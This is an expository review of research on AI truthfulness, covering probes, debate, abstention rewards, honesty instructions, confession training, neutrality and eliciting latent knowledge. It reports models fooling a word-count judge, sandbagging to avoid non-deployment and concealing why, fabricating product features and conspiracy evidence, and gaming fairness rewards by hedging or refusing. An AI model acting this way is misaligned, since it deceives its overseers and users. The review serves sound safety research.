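*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) tests the assumption that when a model avoids a certain kind of answer, it is hiding what it knows. In the story it uses, a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. People who read that Dr Bauer reported the fraud suspect that he partly wanted to harm the colleague. Language models' answers show much less of this suspicion.

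Before the main test, Wu and Shi registered two competing explanations: either the model represents little malice and reports that accurately, or it represents more malice than it reports, perhaps because it was trained not to suggest malice. They used probes to measure each motive inside Google's Gemma 4 12B just before it gave a rating. They put both figures on a scale where 1 matches texts that state the motive outright and 0 matches texts that state an opposite one. The table shows the results when Dr Bauer reports the fraud inside his clinic.

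| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to harm the colleague | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

The results did not support the hypothesis that the model was suppressing malice. The differences for the first two motives were small enough to be due to chance. However, the model did credit Dr Bauer with more duty and concern than the internal readings showed.

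The probes could detect malice, since the internal reading rose to about 1 when the story said that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague. In a similar story where the model wrote its own explanation, it mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues in at most 1% of replies, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's replies. After Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the whistleblower a grudge, that share rose to between 55% and 93%.

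These results don't show that training removed a belief in malice, because the internal readings were no higher in an earlier version of the model that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. The results also come from one fairly small model, and a probe can miss information that the model stores in another form. Nobody knows Dr Bauer's real motives, so the model's low ratings for malice may be no less accurate than people's higher ones.

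### How far contagion goes

The strong contagion claim, that protecting one falsehood eventually ruins a source's other reports and its rules of reasoning, does not fit this evidence. A model can use a false law of gravity and still recognise it as false, and auditors can report honestly once someone pays them to. The evidence does support a weaker claim for language models, that training a model to state what it represents as false can make it less trustworthy on unrelated subjects, although this depends heavily on the model and the data. Among people, the debaters' results support the modest claim that arguing one side shifts what a person thinks about that subject.

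Neither claim establishes that selecting among truths in one subject makes a model less honest in others. The experiments that found spread mostly trained models on false or harmful answers, and the therapist experiment rewarded satisfaction without limiting the model to true statements. A direct test would train one copy of a model to mention only the benefits of medicines, another to mention benefits and side effects equally often, and a third to invent benefits, then compare their answers about an unrelated subject such as used cars. If the first copy became less honest about cars, selection alone would be enough to cause spread, whereas a change in only the third copy would point to fabrication as the cause.

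## Whether truthfulness can be restored while other goals remain

Few sources can give up their other goals to become truthful. Companies have to sell things, and lawyers have to argue for their clients. Registered reports and the Gujarat audit reform improved reporting without requiring anyone to give up a career or a fee. But journals can commit to publishing a study in advance only if nobody knows the results yet, and back-checks need somebody who can repeat the measurement. Other remedies are meant for cases where one or both of these conditions are missing.

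### Advocates on opposite sides

Courts hear from both sides and let each side's lawyers be partial. In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when this arrangement reveals the truth. Suppose a regulator is choosing a limit for a chemical on a scale from 0 to 100, and a study proves that the right limit is 40. The manufacturer wants a higher limit and an environmental group wants a lower one. Both have the study, and the regulator believes whatever evidence she sees. If the evidence she has seen points to 60, the environmental group gains by showing her the study, and if it points to 20, the manufacturer does. One side therefore has a reason to show her more unless the evidence already points to 40.

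Unlike the buyers of used cars, this regulator does not have to be suspicious of silence, which is a large advantage because people in experiments were not suspicious enough. But competition works only if, whenever the decision is wrong, someone who has the missing evidence prefers the right decision. If the regulator hears only from two rival manufacturers, neither will show her the study because both want a high limit, and adding a third manufacturer would not help. Competition also fails if the group that would gain from the study has never seen it.

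Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained in 1999 why an institution might hire two advocates instead of one impartial investigator. Suppose a city is deciding whether to widen a road, narrow it or leave it alone. It cannot see how hard an investigator searches, so it can pay him only according to what it decides. If he earns a bonus when his findings lead the city to change the road, he will stop searching once he finds a good reason to widen it, because an equally good reason to narrow it would cancel the first and lose him the bonus. If the city instead pays one advocate when it widens the road and another when it narrows it, both have a reason to search. However, each will hide evidence that helps the other, and the city won't see that evidence unless the other advocate also finds it.

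### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems by having two copies of a model argue for different answers. A judge picks a winner, and the winner gets the reward. This doesn't reward truth directly, but they hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. The debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. Persuasiveness had the opposite effect on the models trained as prosecutors, whose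 juror heard no defence and could not check a quotation.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks the same year. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with judges answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics. A debater can settle what a story says by quoting it, but a dispute over a long argument may depend on a step that the judge cannot assess. Beth Barnes and Christiano had reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could win with an argument so tangled that the honest debater knew it was wrong but could not find the flaw. In 2025 Irving and others published a form of debate designed to prevent this, with a proof that relies on assumptions about the arguments. Two copies of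 a model may also have the same blind spots, so that neither points out what the other missed.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argued that right-or-wrong grading teaches language models to guess, but they did not train any models to test this. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it by training two copies of a model. One copy got 1 point for a right answer, 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer. The other got 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

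The difference matters because training reinforces only the answers that score above the average. Suppose the model responds to a question four times, twice with a wrong answer and twice with "I don't know". With the two-way reward, all four responses score −1, so training reinforces none of them. With the three-way reward, the wrong answers score −1 and the admissions of ignorance score 0, which is above the average of −0.5, so training reinforces the admissions. If the model instead gives two right answers, one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the average is 0.25 and training discourages the admission. In general, training reinforces admitting ignorance when wrong answers outnumber right ones.

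The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model could consult retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-way reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and the error rate by 20.1 points compared with the two-way reward. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward declined to answer 84.5% of the time and was wrong the rest of the time. The model trained with the two-way reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

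Accuracy dropped more in other tests. Over four sets of questions, three of which the models had not trained on, models trained with the three-way reward answered 44.4% correctly, compared with 52.2% for those trained with the two-way reward. After the three-way training, a Qwen model without documents answered 24.9% of the CRAG questions correctly, down from 30.6% before any training, though its errors fell from 48.1% to 8.7%.

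Developers can choose how many right answers to give up for fewer errors. Wei, Yang and colleagues increased the reward for admitting ignorance from zero to half a point, which raised the confidence needed to make answering worthwhile from 50% to 75%. Llama's errors fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but its right answers also fell, from 56.6% to 50.5%. The researchers conclude that zero is the best reward for an admission. That conclusion depends on their final score, which also counts an admission as zero. If an admission earned half a point there too, the more cautious model would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

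These results are good evidence that a reward can reduce fabrication without making a model useless. But the reward covered only accuracy and admitted ignorance, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement would last if the model were also rewarded for pleasing users. The questions also had short answers that a grader could look up. A model that answers such questions perfectly could still mislead with true statements when someone asks it to compare two medicines.

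### When telling a model to be honest works

Instructing a model takes much less work than training it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against the theory. On average, belief rose by 11.9 points when GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it.

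In another study, the researchers added an instruction to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". With it, the model raised belief in conspiracy theories by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11.0. The share of false claims it made when promoting a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The researchers recruited the participants for the versions with and without the instruction separately, so differences between the two groups could explain a little of the change, but probably not most of it.

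In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, the model's arguments were 64% as effective as before. Taken together, weaker arguments seem to have mattered at least as much as the model switching sides.

The instruction did not stop the model from misleading people with true statements. Belief in the conspiracy theories still rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate. Most of its claims in favour of the theories were true even without the instruction. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model emphasised suggestive facts and left out their context. In the first study, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims brought belief below its starting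 level. That remedy is harder to apply when a misleading argument contains few false claims.

Product listings seem to show the opposite. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models act as sellers in a simulated market built from real catalogues. Each seller saw some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. The researchers counted a feature as fabricated if the seller added it and the full catalogue record did not support it. They tried six honesty instructions, including a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist. When the sellers were also told to win, 43% to 93% of the features they added were fabricated, compared with 82% to 99% without any honesty instruction.

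The clearest difference is in the instructions: GPT-4o had to balance persuasion with accuracy in the conspiracy experiment, whereas the seller models had to win by any means or match their rivals. GPT-4o also had more relevant information. Its training data included a great deal about chemtrails, so it can usually distinguish true claims from false ones, but a seller model given half a catalogue entry had no way to check whether a jacket was waterproof. The seller could have left the feature out, but products in the most competitive markets were nearly identical, so extra claims were the only way to stand out. GPT-4o could use true but suggestive facts instead.

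The percentages also measure different things. If a seller repeats eight true features and adds one true feature and one false one, its fabrication rate is 50% because half of the added features are false, but only 10% of all its claims are false. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

Developers can also train models to be harder to misuse. Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the conspiracy theory in only 21% of conversations, and belief in it fell by 14 points on average. The other three mostly complied, and 41% to 89% of their claims were false.

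### A penalty based on complaints

Competition did not make the sellers more honest, because each described only its own product and could not challenge a rival's claims. The platform could not check the claims either. It saw only complaints, but some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that uses only these complaints. Let *D* be the share of buyers who complain and *r* the seller's reputation from 0 to 1. When *D* is above 0.075, the seller's reputation falls by

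*c* × (1 + 3.6*r*) × (*D* − 0.075),

where *c* sets the overall severity. Otherwise there is no penalty, which protects an honest seller whose only complaints are mistaken ones. The penalty is heavier for sellers with good reputations because buyers are assumed to scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each complaint against one represents more deception. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty with no allowance for mistakes.

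Lower reputations protected buyers by steering them away from dishonest sellers, but on their own they barely changed how much the sellers fabricated. Sellers fabricated less when the researchers also used a note after each fall in reputation to ask the seller to reconsider whatever might have caused it. If the seller kept the note in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. A vaguer note inserted at the same points had almost no effect.

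Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest. Their experiment does not fully establish this, because every seller that received the effective note also lost reputation, and the note may have worked partly as an instruction. The prosecutors' habits changed when a penalty was part of their training reward. The sellers were not trained on the penalty, so they do not retain lost sales and need to be reminded of them.

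The penalty also depends on buyers noticing that they have been misled. Buyers soon discover that a jacket leaks, but few will ever learn that their "organic" cotton was not organic. Suppose 30% of misled buyers complain, along with 5% of satisfied ones. A seller can then mislead a tenth of its buyers without being penalised, because its complaint rate is only 7.5% (0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5%). If only 7.5% of misled buyers complain, the seller can mislead every buyer and still have the same complaint rate.

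### Rewarding confessions separately

A developer can also leave the main reward unchanged and ask the model for a second, honest report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this. After its main answer, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate scorer rewards this confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more by admitting it.

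Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases on average. The share of violations it did not confess must be higher. For example, if it had broken its instructions in 22% of cases, it would have failed to confess one violation in five.

In one OpenAI experiment, a model had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words, but the judge scoring it was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

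*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a judge that can be fooled may still encourage honesty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the scorer, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. If it then denies cheating, it may again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But if it confesses, it can show exactly how it cheated, and the judge can check one admitted fault more easily than search a whole program for hidden ones. If the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, confessing is more likely to be rewarded than denying.

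When the cheating is subtle, honesty can be the worse strategy for the model. If the judge has a 1% chance of spotting a hidden fault and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it, the model does better by keeping quiet or by admitting to a trivial fault instead.

Barak and colleagues report that training generally made confessions more explicit. An exception was a test for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, in which the model had been told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, it was less likely to confess fully, and in most of these cases it admitted giving wrong answers without saying it had done so to stay below the limit. Such a confession can be true and still omit what a safety team most needs to know. The researchers also warn that a model may answer their questions honestly without mentioning problems they had not thought to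 ask about.

Asking a model for a report without training it to be honest in that report seems to work less well. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model filled in a separate record alongside its answer, and the record repeated the answer's account of events instead of correcting it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their behaviour from a description of a situation. The models' direct predictions barely correlated with what they did, and they understated harmful behaviour. However, predicting behaviour this way is harder than describing an answer they have just given.

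Models can also confess falsely. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B claimed to have four traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. False confessions make true ones less informative to an audience that cannot tell them apart.

Confession training also changes the model that writes the main answers, so it could in theory make those answers worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in a small add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. With either method, the main answer may still be misleading, and the confession doesn't help users who never see it.

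### Leaving opinions unmoved

Where people disagree about what is true, a developer might try to make a chatbot neutral instead. An apparently simple test of neutrality is whether talking to the chatbot changes anyone's opinion. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) cites an experiment in which conversations with several language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. A developer could measure such shifts and train the model until they disappeared.

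Stray argues that this would produce a machine that tries to stop people from changing their minds. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that a policing policy reduced crime, and the best studies would raise that to 80%. A chatbot rewarded for leaving her at 50% could earn more reward by omitting those studies or balancing them with weaker ones. Bird and Frug's bureaucrat similarly kept a politician uncertain by choosing which genuine evidence to show her. Good evidence can also shift opinions, so a shift towards one candidate does not show that a chatbot is biased.

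Stray's alternative is "maximum equal approval". Developers would ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view, then choose the answer with the highest approval that both sides share. If 90% of one side and 20% of the other approve of one answer, while 55% of each side approve of another, developers would choose the second, though it may still change people's minds.

This rewards fairness as the participants see it, which can differ from accuracy. Stray expects accurate answers to do well if both sides care about accuracy, because people will object when an answer leaves out their evidence. But if neither side wants to hear a fact, neither will object if it is left out, just as neither manufacturer would show the regulator the study. Someone must also decide which sides count, because giving believers in a flat Earth equal weight would make an answer about the planet's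 shape worse.

Models can also game scores for even-handedness. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) rewarded models for treating paired political requests alike. When the reward covered only tone, models learned to hedge and refuse. When it covered only helpfulness, they learned to support whatever position the user asked for. Combining the two rewards prevented both behaviors, but a model that treats two sides alike can still be wrong about both.

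### The photograph in front of the camera

All the remedies that reward honesty need a judge, and a judge can reward only the truths it recognises. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center called this difficulty the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, meaning information that a model has but may not report.

In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, so the people still see a diamond. Suppose the AI has worked out what happened. Its owners want to train it to answer "Is the diamond still there?" truthfully, so they reward answers that match their own judgement.

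The AI could earn a high score either by reporting what it knows or by predicting what a person watching the camera would say. If people are right in 990 of 1,000 training cases and fooled in the other 10, the truthful AI matches their judgement 990 times and the one that predicts people matches it all 1,000 times, so the reward slightly favours predicting people over telling the truth. If the owners remove every case in which they might have been fooled, both habits score equally well, and the reward does not determine which one the AI learns.

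The forecaster whose checker sometimes recorded rain on dry days had the same incentive to predict what the checker would record instead of the weather. Her viewers could correct for this because they knew how often the checker was wrong, but the vault's owners can't because they don't know when they are being fooled.

The example does not prove that real models will learn the wrong habit. Reporting what it knows may be easier for a model than simulating a person, and honesty may carry over from questions people can check to those they can't. Training the censored Qwen models to be honest about other subjects made them more truthful about Chinese politics, which is some evidence that honesty carries over. But researchers could verify that improvement only because they knew the censored facts. Confessions would help if the AI could point to the photograph, but would help less if the theft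 were too complicated for the owners to follow.

### Truthfulness training and political lean

A model trained to reward truth can also reward something its trainers did not intend. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models, which score answers in RLHF, to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets, covering science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday facts, and trained models of three sizes on each. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic. Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and larger models usually leaned further left.

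Political content in the training data probably doesn't explain the left lean. The researchers found it in about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. They also tested whether true statements and left-leaning ones share a style, such as using "not" less often. A very simple model based only on short word sequences showed a similar lean on the everyday facts but not on the other three sets, and the cause remains unknown.

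The political lean also varied by topic. The reward models favoured the left most strongly on labour unions, but favoured the right on the death penalty and taxation. This suggests they had not simply learned to prefer one party.

The experiment by Fulay and colleagues shows that a reward trained on apparently uncontroversial facts can favour one side on questions its designers never meant it to score. A developer who used such a reward to train a chatbot might not notice, because the chatbot would still do well on science questions. The experiment does not show either that the truth leans left or that the training was biased. Fulay and colleagues did not establish which of the political statements were true, and many such statements express values that facts cannot settle. Another language model wrote the statements and may have phrased one side's views more carefully.

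*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) later found a smaller effect of this kind with a different cue, the job of the person posting a claim. The study asked language models to judge the same claims when the poster was, for example, a line cook or an accountant, and compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. All six families of models became better at telling true claims from false ones. But two models trained with an openly published method called Tülu 3, or a version of it, also became more inclined to doubt people with lower-status jobs, by less than one percentage point.

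One of the two models started from the same Llama model that Meta had trained by its own method, and Meta's version showed no such change. The effect therefore seems to come from this training method. None of the seven commercial models that AlDahoul and Zaki tested in October 2026 was more suspicious of people with lower-status jobs. The researchers could detect such a small bias only because they changed the job and kept the claim the same. A test of accuracy alone would have shown only that both models had improved.
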